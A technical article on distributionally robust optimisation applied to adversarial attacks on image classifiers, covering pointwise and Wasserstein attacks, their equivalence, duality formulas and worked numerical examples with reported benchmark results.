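# Distributionally robust optimisation for adversarial learning, and the entropic relaxation of its transport problems

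## What are adversarial examples, ambiguity sets and transport costs?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a branch of mathematical optimisation for making decisions when even the probabilities are uncertain. It picks the decision that does best under the worst distribution in a set of plausible ones, rather than the decision that does best on average under one estimated distribution. The field developed in operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Machine-learning researchers later used the same mathematics to describe attacks on trained models. Tampering with a classifier's inputs changes the distribution of data it receives, so limiting the tampering also limits how far that distribution can move.

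### Attacks on single inputs

Supervised learning starts from pairs $(x,y)$ of an input and its correct label, say a photograph and the word "cat". A model with parameters $\theta$ predicts a label for $x$, and a loss function $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ scores the prediction, with higher values for worse ones. The simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Neural networks train on a smooth stand-in, usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The risk of the model is its expected loss under the distribution $P$ that generates the data:

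$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

We don't know $P$, so we can't compute this number. Empirical risk minimisation instead looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the average loss over $n$ observed examples. This average is the expected loss under the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which puts probability $1/n$ on each example.

A model can have a very low average loss and still fail on inputs very close to ones it gets right. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies the use of such examples as an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model but not its training data. The mathematics below assumes what NIST calls a white-box attacker, one with full knowledge of the model. Few real attackers know that much, but a defender must assume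 they do in order to test the worst case.

"Slightly" needs a definition. The pointwise attacker may move every input by at most a fixed radius $r$, in some distance $d$. For images the usual distance is $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel, so with $r=0.1$ and pixel values between 0 and 1 the attacker may brighten or darken every pixel by up to a tenth of the full range. The adversarial risk is the expected loss after this attacker has moved each input to its worst allowed position:

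$$R_r(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le r}\ell(\theta;x',y)\Big].$$

The label $y$ stays fixed, and $r=0$ gives back the ordinary risk.

In a small example, the inputs are points on a line and the data are three equally likely points: 0 and 1, labelled "minus", and 3, labelled "plus". The classifier predicts "plus" at 1.5 and above, and "minus" below. It classifies all three points correctly, so its zero-one risk is 0. An attacker with $r=1/2$ can move the point at 1 to 1.5, where it is misclassified, but cannot move either of the others across the threshold. The adversarial risk is therefore 1/3. With $r=2$, all three points can cross, so the adversarial risk is 1.

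For a neural network the inner maximum is much harder to find. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proved that computing the exact worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the piecewise-linear units common in image classifiers. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss step by step:

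$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x^{t},y)\big).$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether a brighter or darker value raises the loss. The attacker changes every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then clips any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $r$. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size $r$.

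PGD can stop at a local maximum, so the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the true inner maximum, and a better attack may still fool a model that survives PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give evidence for trusting PGD anyway in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random positions around each of a few test images. The end points were about as far apart as random points would be, yet their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods do not find.

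Adversarial training is the attempt to minimise the adversarial risk over the model's parameters, which makes it a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le r}\ell(\theta;x',y)\Big].$$

In practice, training runs PGD on each example in a batch against the current model, updates $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed examples, and repeats. A small true value of this objective would guarantee that few allowed attacks succeed, but PGD only approximates the maximum, so the training procedure doesn't provide that guarantee. NIST makes the same criticism of defences in this area generally, saying that people adopt them because they appear to work, without the kind of security proofs that cryptographers have.

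### Sets of distributions

The general DRO problem has the same min-max shape, with one change. The maximum runs over whole distributions $Q$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

The set $\mathcal U$ is the ambiguity set. A useful one contains more than $\hat P_n$ but not every distribution on a region. If it contains only $\hat P_n$, the problem is ordinary empirical risk minimisation. If it contains every distribution on some region, the worst $Q$ puts all its probability on the point where the loss is highest, and average behaviour no longer matters.

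An adversarial attack is a distributional shift chosen by an opponent, but an ambiguity set can also be useful when no opponent is involved. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) distinguishes the distribution behind the historical data from the one in force when the decision is used. In its example, a newsvendor who optimises against last year's demand orders too little if this year's demand is higher.

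Early ambiguity sets, like Scarf's, fixed a few moments such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include many distributions that ample data would rule out. Most current work instead uses a ball, which contains all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, normally $\hat P_n$. The choice of distance determines which attacks the ball contains, and two families of distance dominate.

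An f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. It has the form $D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P[f(dQ/dP)]$, where $dQ/dP$ is the ratio of the two probabilities and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The best-known member is relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big].$$

It is 0 when the distributions are equal, and about 0.23 when $P$ puts 1/3 on each of three points and $Q$ puts 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 on them.

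If $Q$ puts any probability where $P$ has none, the relative entropy is infinite. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, object to KL balls on this ground, because every such $Q$ falls outside the ball however large its radius. Around a finite dataset, then, a KL ball holds nothing but reweightings of the examples already observed. (Some f-divergences, total variation among them, do allow new points, but as Kuhn and colleagues note, most of the DRO literature adds a condition that excludes them.)

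Reweighting is a sensible model of a change in the mix of data, such as more night-time photographs than in the training set, but it cannot describe an input perturbation. In the three-point problem, the classifier is right at 0, 1 and 3, so every reweighting of those points has zero loss, and a KL ball of any size around that data contains no adversarial example.

### Transport plans and the Wasserstein distance

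The second family measures how far probability has to travel. Picture two distributions as two piles of sand of equal total mass. A transport plan, also called a coupling, is a joint distribution $\pi(x,x')$ saying how much mass moves from each source point $x$ to each target point $x'$. The amounts leaving each source must add up to the first distribution, and the amounts arriving at each target must add up to the second. Given a cost $c(x,x')$ for moving one unit of mass from $x$ to $x'$, the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

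$$W_c(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[c(x,x')\big].$$

Suppose $P$ has half its mass at 0 and half at 3, $Q$ has half at 1 and half at 4, and the cost is the distance travelled. Three of the possible plans are:

| Plan | 0 → 1 | 0 → 4 | 3 → 1 | 3 → 4 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pile shifts by one | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Each pile splits evenly | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
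| The piles cross over | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3 |

Every other plan is a mixture of the first and the last, so the minimum is 1, which is the Wasserstein distance. The relative entropy between the two distributions is infinite because they have no point in common, and it would still be infinite if each pile had moved by only a thousandth. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) gives the Wasserstein distance's sensitivity to geometry as the reason that Wasserstein sets suit perturbed data.

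Using squared distance as the cost makes long moves count much more relative to short ones, and the three plans then have total costs of 1, 5.5 and 10. Many texts take the cost to be the $p$-th power of a distance and then take the $p$-th root of the total, which gives the $p$-Wasserstein distance. Sinha and colleagues mostly use squared distances and leave out the root. Here $W_c$ always means the minimum total cost, with no root.

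A distributional attacker may choose any $Q$ with $W_c(\hat P_n,Q)\le\rho$, where $\rho$ is a budget for the average transport cost. In the three-point problem, with distance as the cost, moving the mass of 1/3 at 1 to 1.5 has an average cost of $\tfrac13\times\tfrac12=\tfrac16$, so a budget of $\rho=1/6$ allows an error rate of 1/3. With half that budget, the attacker can move half of that mass across the threshold and get an error rate of 1/6. A pointwise attacker with $r=1/6$ cannot raise the error rate, because no point lies that close to the threshold. In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, Staib and Jegelka (2017) explain that the pointwise attacker perturbs each example independently, while the distributional one perturbs all of them jointly under a shared budget and can use it on the most vulnerable examples.

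These plans have moved inputs and left labels alone, and the cost function has to enforce that. Mass in a classification problem sits on pairs $(x,y)$. If changing $y$ were free, an attacker could make every correct prediction count as wrong by relabelling the data, with $\rho=0$ and no input touched. That would be no attack on the model, because a perturbed photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Sinha and colleagues therefore use a label-preserving cost:

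$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}c_x(x,x') & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Any plan that moves mass from one label to another now has infinite cost, so no finite budget allows it. Infinite costs can impose other limits too. Sinha and colleagues point out that an attack can be confined to a small patch of an image by assigning infinite cost to changes elsewhere. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, also make the cost infinite for any move longer than the radius $r$, and zero for shorter ones.

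### Two kinds of Wasserstein attack, and the symbols

The phrase "Wasserstein attack" has two meanings in this literature. In the account above, the mass is probability and each point is a complete data item, so a photograph is one point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) applies the same distance inside a single image, where the mass is brightness and the points are pixels. A radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel.

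This changes which perturbations count as small. Wong and colleagues illustrate this with a six-pixel image. Shifting the image one pixel to the right is a small change in their distance, because all the brightness moves just one step, but a large one in $\ell_\infty$, because individual pixels change completely. Turning every pixel slightly greyer is a small change in $\ell_\infty$ but a large one in their distance, because brightness has to cross half the image. They note that Sinha and colleagues perturb the data distribution, whereas their own method perturbs each example. In the terms used here, theirs is a pointwise attacker with an unusual choice of $d$.

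One can replace the budget $\rho$ with a penalty $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost, so that the attacker maximises $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\lambda W_c(\hat P_n,Q)$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attacker weaker. In the three-point problem, moving the point at 1 across the threshold increases this objective only if $\lambda<2$. The point at 0 must move three times as far, so moving it across increases the objective only if $\lambda<2/3$. Many methods also add a relative-entropy term to the transport problem, which spreads the plan out and makes it easier to compute. The temperature $\tau$ is the weight of this term, and setting $\tau=0$ recovers the original problem.

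Published notation is inconsistent, and $\varepsilon$ is the worst offender.

| Symbol | Meaning | Other notation |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ | Farthest that any one input may move | $\varepsilon$ in Mądry and colleagues, Meunier and colleagues, and Staib and Jegelka |
| $\rho$ | Budget for the average transport cost | $\eta$ in Meunier and colleagues; $r$ in Kuhn and colleagues; $\varepsilon$ in Staib and Jegelka |
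| $\lambda$ | Price per unit of transport cost | $\gamma$ in Sinha and colleagues |
| $\tau$ | Weight of the entropy term | $\varepsilon$ in Wang and colleagues; $1/\lambda$ in Wong and colleagues |

In Wong and colleagues' pixel-level work, $\varepsilon$ is the budget for the total cost of moving brightness between pixels. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020), $\varepsilon$ is that budget divided by the image's total mass. Mądry and colleagues also use $\rho(\theta)$ for the adversarial risk, not a budget.

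## When is attacking each input the same as choosing a worst-case distribution?

Adversarial training searches for the worst position of each input, and DRO searches for the worst distribution. The two searches have the same answer if transport is free up to the radius $r$ and infinitely expensive beyond it. Meunier and colleagues proved this in 2021 for the cost

$$c_r\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d(x,x')\le r \text{ and } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

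Under this cost, a transport plan that moves any mass too far has infinite average cost, and every other plan costs nothing. The size of the budget $\rho$ therefore makes no difference. For every $\rho\ge 0$, the ambiguity set is the set $\mathcal A_r(P)$ of distributions that some label-preserving plan can reach from $P$ without moving any mass farther than $r$. The theorem is that

$$R_r(\theta)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal A_r(P)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

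To prove the equality, we first let the pointwise attacker send each input to its worst allowed position. The resulting distribution is in $\mathcal A_r(P)$, so the right side is at least as large as the left. Conversely, any $Q$ in $\mathcal A_r(P)$ comes from a plan in which mass that starts at $x$ ends within $r$ of $x$, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum over that ball. Averaging over all the mass shows that the right side is no larger than the left.

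### What the equivalence needs, and what it gives

A neural network's loss has many local maxima as a function of the input, but the expected loss is linear in $Q$: a half-and-half mixture of two distributions has the average of their expected losses. The set $\mathcal A_r(P)$ is convex, because a mixture of two plans that move mass at most $r$ also moves mass at most $r$. It is also weakly compact, at least where closed balls are compact, as they are in any finite-dimensional space. Mass that stays within $r$ of its starting point cannot escape to infinity, and a limit of plans that move mass at most $r$ also moves it at most $r$. Compactness guarantees that a worst distribution exists.

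This doesn't make the worst distribution any easier to compute. The linear problem has infinitely many variables, and solving it still means finding the worst position in every ball.

Linearity does explain why an attacker who knows the classifier has no need to randomise. Suppose an input can reach two positions, with losses 0.4 and 0.9. Tossing a coin between them gives an expected loss of 0.65, and always choosing the worse position gives 0.9. One destination per input is therefore enough. (Randomising can help an attacker who must commit before seeing the classifier, which is the subject of a later section.)

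Meunier and colleagues assume that the loss is non-negative, bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. Upper semicontinuity means that the loss at a point is never lower than the values it approaches nearby. Without it, there may be no worst input. For example, a loss that rises towards 1 as the input approaches some point, but is 0 at that point, has no maximum. The zero-one loss meets these conditions if the classifier's scores are continuous and ties count as errors. Cross-entropy is unbounded in general, but for any given continuous network it is bounded on images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

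Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, separate these conditions. The worst-case loss is a supremum over uncountably many positions, so it may not be measurable, which would leave its expectation undefined. They show that in Euclidean space the equality holds for any Lebesgue-measurable loss, which covers any loss met in practice. For general losses, they use upper semicontinuity to prove the further claim that a deterministic attack reaches the worst case.

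Pydi and Jog state the result in terms of the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest radius for which some plan moves essentially no mass any farther. With labels fixed, $\mathcal A_r(P)$ is the ball of radius $r$ in this distance. It is the limiting case of the balls in the $p$-Wasserstein distance, which limit a power mean of the moves:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[d(x,x')^p]\big)^{1/p}\le\delta.$$

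As before, the cost is $d^p$ and the budget is $\rho=\delta^p$. Setting $p=1$ limits the average move, and $p=2$ limits the root mean square move. As $p$ grows, the constraint depends more on the longest moves, and $p=\infty$ limits only the longest move.

Staib and Jegelka had already proved in 2017 that, with $\delta=r$, the distributional attacker is at least as strong as the pointwise one for every $p$, and exactly as strong at $p=\infty$. The inequality holds because a pointwise attack moves no point farther than $r$, so the power mean of the distances is at most $r$. Meunier and colleagues write that no earlier work had given an exact reformulation, but they don't cite this workshop paper. The short proof in the 2017 paper assumes that a worst position exists and that the attacker can choose it measurably, which the later papers prove.

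### A limit on the average

Suppose a classifier is right on three equally likely points at distances 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 from the decision boundary, and a point on the boundary counts as an error. A pointwise attacker who can move each point by at most $r=0.3$ can flip only the nearest one, so the error is 1/3.

Now let the attacker move points any distance, as long as the average move is at most $\rho=0.3$. The nearest point is the cheapest to flip, so the attacker starts there and works outwards until the budget runs out:

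| Distance to boundary | Cost of flipping the whole point | Mass flipped | Budget spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/30 | 1/3 | 1/30 |
| 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 0.9 | 3/10 | 1/9 | 1/10 |
| Total | 1/2 | 7/9 | 3/10 |

After flipping the first two points, the attacker has 0.1 left, which is enough to move one third of the last point's mass, or 1/9 of the total, over a distance of 0.9. The error rises from 1/3 under the pointwise limit to 7/9. The attacker gains because flipping the near point uses only 0.1 of the 0.3 that the pointwise limit allows, and because most of the far point's mass can stay where it is.

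Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, give the general rule. If $d_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to the nearest error and $v_i$ is the mass that the attacker moves there, the worst-case error is

$$\max_{v}\;\sum_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i d_i v_i\le\rho,\qquad 0\le v_i\le \tfrac1n.$$

This is a fractional knapsack problem, and taking the points in order of distance, nearest first, solves it exactly. The next section gets the same 7/9 from a dual calculation with a penalty on movement. While the budget is too small to flip one whole point, the added error is $\rho$ divided by the smallest distance. In the example, the error is $10\rho$ for any budget up to 1/30, whereas a pointwise attacker with a radius below 0.1 adds no error.

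Only the last point that the attacker reaches needs to split. If splitting were forbidden, the error in the example would be 2/3, but in a test set of 10,000 images the error would change by at most one image. For losses that change at a limited rate, Staib and Jegelka quote a similar bound from Gao and Kleywegt, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Splitting is unnecessary if the attacker faces a penalty per unit of transport instead of a fixed budget, because the best move for one input then no longer depends on how far the others move. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this to write the penalised problem as a search over deterministic transport maps.

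The exponent $p$ matters a lot. With $\delta=0.3$ throughout, the same three points give these worst-case errors:

| $p$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

So a robustness figure for a "Wasserstein attack of size 0.3" means little unless it comes with the value of $p$.

### Distributional attacks on trained networks

Staib and Jegelka tested their version on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their training algorithm stores a separate perturbation budget for each training image and shifts budget between the images in a batch. All the budgets started at 0.1. As $p$ rose from 2 to 7, the learned budgets clustered more tightly around 0.1, as the theory predicts.

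They then attacked the trained networks with an iterated pointwise attack, and the networks trained with ordinary adversarial training against that attack were the most robust. They suggest that their algorithm may not have reached the worst case, or that the network lost some pointwise robustness in exchange for resistance to a stronger attacker. But the comparison favoured pointwise training, because they never tested the networks against a distributional attack.

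In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), Bai, He and colleagues pointed out that even papers that motivated their training with distributional attackers generally evaluated the results with pointwise attacks. They therefore built a distributional attack using sensitivity analysis, which measures how fast the worst-case loss grows as the budget increases from zero.

For a small budget, moving an input a distance $s$ in its best direction raises its loss by about $g\,s$, where $g$ is the size of the loss gradient at that input. (For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $g$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.) The attacker then only has to divide the budget, maximising $\mathbb{E}[g\,s]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[s^p]\le\delta^p$. The solution is

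$$s=\delta\Big(\frac{g}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1},\qquad \Upsilon=\big(\mathbb{E}[g^q]\big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

and the expected loss rises by about $\delta\,\Upsilon$. With $p=2$, each input moves in proportion to its gradient. If two equally likely inputs have gradients of size 1 and 3, they move about $0.45\delta$ and $1.34\delta$, which raises the average loss by $2.24\delta$. Moving both by $\delta$ would raise it by only $2\delta$. With $p=\infty$ the exponent $q-1$ is zero, so every input moves by $\delta$, and for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations the formula is the fast gradient sign method.

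The full attack, W-PGD, takes 50 small steps of this kind and rescales all the perturbations together after each step to stay within the budget. Its success depends heavily on the choice of loss. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so the attack keeps using budget on that image. The DLR loss, which compares the correct label's score with its closest rival's, has the same problem, so Bai and colleagues set it to zero on misclassified images.

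They ran the attack with $p=2$ on leading networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. The test images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For comparison they used AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of pointwise attacks. The table gives average accuracy under attack:

| Attack | $\ell_\infty$, budget 8/255 | $\ell_2$, budget 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
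| AutoAttack (pointwise) | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W-PGD, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W-PGD, DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W-PGD, rectified DLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

With the rectified loss, the distributional attack removed another 12 to 14 points of accuracy. Three of the other four accuracies under W-PGD are higher than under AutoAttack. The true worst-case accuracy cannot be higher, so those W-PGD attacks did not find the worst case.

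Accuracy against pointwise attacks was also a poor predictor of how far a network's score would drop under W-PGD. Two networks on the leaderboard scored 51.6% and 51.1% against pointwise $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but 29.7% and 42.9% against W-PGD. Some of the gap between their W-PGD scores may reflect how well the attack worked on each network.

Bai and colleagues' own checks showed that W-PGD was not optimal. For 1,000 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a larger image dataset, they used a slower method to find a small perturbation that changed the classification of each one. A budget equal to the root mean square of those perturbations' sizes is therefore enough to change all 1,000 classifications, but W-PGD changed only 934 with that budget. They also warn that the sensitivity formula is reliable only for small budgets, and that 8/255 is outside that range for many networks.

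Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) later returned to the knapsack problem in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* and found much stronger attacks. They search for the nearest misclassified position for each image, shorten each move by bisection until it just crosses the decision boundary, and then allocate the budget with a linear program. On one CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy from 84.6% to 55.5%, and W-PGD reduced it to 46.7%. Reallocating the budget over an enlarged set of W-PGD's attack points lowered it to 31.4%, and Le and colleagues' own search lowered it to 25.2%. With $p=1$, accuracy fell to 12.9%. At most one image's probability mass needs to be split, so nearly all of the improvement comes from choosing targets well and moving images no farther than necessary. These figures are upper bounds on the network's true robust accuracy, because a better search might find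 nearer errors.

The equivalence holds separately for each loss, but different losses can rank classifiers differently, which limits what the equivalence can do for training. For any positive budget and any $p$, including the pointwise case, Le and colleagues construct a dataset and two classifiers such that the classifier with worst-case error almost 1 has lower worst-case cross-entropy than the one with worst-case error 0.

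### Which limit describes a real attacker better?

The pointwise limit fits an attacker whose inputs are checked one at a time. Someone passing off an altered photograph has to make that photograph look unaltered, and leaving a different one untouched doesn't help. Meunier and colleagues object to average-cost sets because the usual attacker is not allowed to move any point farther than the radius.

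An average budget also makes it less safe to assume that labels stay fixed. In the worked example, some of the mass moved 0.9, three times the pointwise radius. A histogram on Bai and colleagues' conference poster plots the perturbations of individual CIFAR-10 images on an axis that runs up to 24/255, for a budget of 8/255. If a photograph of a cat is moved far enough, it may no longer show a cat, yet the classifier is still marked wrong for giving a different label. This is especially worrying at $p=1$, where the penalty grows only in proportion to distance, and it is a reason to treat the 12.9% figure with caution.

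The average limit fits an attacker who draws on one shared resource and doesn't mind which inputs succeed, such as a spammer sending a million messages or an intruder who must evade a monitor that tracks only aggregate statistics. However, the transport cost then has to measure use of that resource, and it is far from obvious that pixel distance measures an attacker's effort or risk of detection.

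Sampling error is another reason to use an average budget, because the true distribution lies some distance from the training sample. Staib and Jegelka note that if this distance is at most $\delta_1$, then training with a budget of $\delta_1+\delta_2$ protects against pointwise attacks of radius $\delta_2$ on the true distribution. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is poorly suited to measuring sampling error. If the data form two distant clusters of equal probability and the sample splits 49 to 51, then 1% of the mass has to cross the gap. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is then at least as large as the gap, while the average move is only about a hundredth of it.

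For images, though, the available guarantee is weak. The bound that Bai and colleagues use for the distance between the empirical and true distributions shrinks like $n^{-1/k}$ for $n$ examples in $k$ dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so this factor is about 0.996. More data would hardly reduce it unless the images effectively occupy far fewer dimensions.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright argue for using the average budget as a training objective. Once every training point is farther than $r$ from the boundary, the pointwise objective is zero, and moving the boundary farther away cannot lower it. Under a small enough average budget, the best classifier is the one with the largest margin among those that make the fewest errors on the original data. Under a larger budget, it maximises the average distance to the boundary over the most vulnerable fraction of the data.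 These results describe exact minimisers of the worst-case error, which nobody knows how to compute for a deep network.

Protection against pointwise attacks also gives some protection against attacks with an average budget. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves that under an average budget $\rho$, the error is at most the pointwise adversarial risk at radius $r$ plus $\rho/r$, because at most a fraction $\rho/r$ of the mass can move farther than $r$. In the three-point example with $\rho=0.3$, the best choice of radius is just under 0.5, which gives a bound of about $1/3+0.6=0.93$, compared with a true worst case of 0.78. With $\rho=0.03$, a radius just under 0.1 gives a bound of about 0.3, which is almost exactly the true value.

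It may also be possible to train a network for both pointwise and distributional robustness. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned existing RobustBench networks against distributional attacks. The networks became more robust to those attacks and kept their original level of pointwise robustness, although the gains were smaller for networks already trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images.

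## How can a search over all distributions be turned into a computable problem?

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, and even checking whether a given distribution is inside it is #P-hard in general (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023, *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*). This means the check is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Yet the worst expected loss over the ball is often easy to compute, because a search over one number can replace the search over distributions.

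For a fixed model, let $z$ be a complete data item $(x,y)$, let $f(z)=\ell(\theta;z)$ be its loss, and let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the observed data. Then

$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(\hat P_n,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[f(z)]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_z\big[f(z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)\big]\Big\}.$$

The right side is the dual problem, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. The dual objective is convex in $\lambda$, so finding the best $\lambda$ is easy once we can compute the inner maxima.

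### Where the formula comes from

To choose a distribution in the ball, the attacker decides where to send the mass at each data point. Let $Q_i$ be the distribution of destinations for the mass that starts at $z_i$. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{Q_1,\dots,Q_n}\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[f(z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[c(z_i,z)]\le\rho.$$

Only the shared budget connects the data points. Now take any plan within the budget and any price $\lambda\ge0$. The unspent budget is at least zero, so adding $\lambda$ times that amount cannot lower the total:

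$$\begin{aligned}\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[f(z)]&\le\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[f(z)]+\lambda\Big(\rho-\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[c(z_i,z)]\Big)\\&=\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[f(z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)\big]\\&\le\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_i\max_z\big[f(z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The last step replaces an average over destinations with the value at the best destination. This half of the result, called weak duality, holds for every $\lambda$, so a badly chosen $\lambda$ still gives a valid upper bound, though a loose one.

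The best value of $\lambda$ closes the gap because the worst expected loss, $V(\rho)$, is concave in the budget $\rho$. An equal mixture of two plans with transport costs $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ has transport cost $(\rho_1+\rho_2)/2$ and the average of their losses. If $V$ is finite and $\rho>0$, some straight line therefore touches the curve at $\rho$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let $\lambda$ be the slope of that line. Then no other budget $\rho'$ gives a higher value of $V(\rho')-\lambda\rho'$, so $V(\rho)-\lambda\rho$ is the maximum, over plans of any budget, of expected loss minus $\lambda$ times transport cost. Without a budget, an attacker can choose the best position for each data point separately, so this maximum is the average of the inner maxima. Adding $\lambda\rho$ to both sides gives the formula.

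$V$ can be infinite if the loss grows faster than the transport cost. For example, if all the data are at 0, the loss is $z^2$ and the transport cost is $|z|$, an attacker can move a fraction $\rho/M$ of the mass to $M$. The total transport cost is then $\rho$, but the expected loss is $\rho M$, which grows without limit as $M$ increases.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, derived the dual for finite datasets and an important class of losses. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved duality for general reference distributions, upper semicontinuous losses and a wide range of costs. A few days later, Gao and Kleywegt independently posted a very similar theorem in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, for costs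 that are powers of a distance. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extended the result to arbitrary transport costs and measurable losses. They require only that the maximum can be swapped with the average over the data, which is always possible for a finite dataset.

The formula also covers the pointwise attacker. If the transport cost is zero up to distance $r$ and infinite beyond it, the inner maximum for any $\lambda > 0$ is the worst loss within $r$ of the data point. Only the term $\lambda\rho$ then depends on $\lambda$, and it vanishes as $\lambda$ approaches zero, leaving the adversarial risk.

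### The margin example, solved by price

The previous section found a worst-case error of 7/9 for three points at distances 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 from the decision boundary, with a budget of 0.3. The dual gives the same answer. For a point at distance $d$, the attacker can leave it in place and gain nothing, or move it to the boundary and gain an error of 1 minus a penalty of $\lambda d$. The inner maximum is therefore $\max(0,1-\lambda d)$. Blanchet and Murthy give this formula for worst-case probabilities in general.

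| Price $\lambda$ | Point at 0.1 | Point at 0.5 | Point at 0.9 | $\lambda\rho$ | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 1/0.9 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The bound is $1-0.2\lambda$ for $\lambda\le 1/0.9$ and $2/3+0.1\lambda$ for $1/0.9\le\lambda\le 2$. Beyond $\lambda=2$ it rises faster. The minimum is at $\lambda=1/0.9$, where both expressions equal 7/9.

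At this penalty rate, moving the farthest point gains the attacker 1 and incurs a penalty of 1, so the attacker may move any fraction of its mass. The budget sets this fraction at one third, as before.

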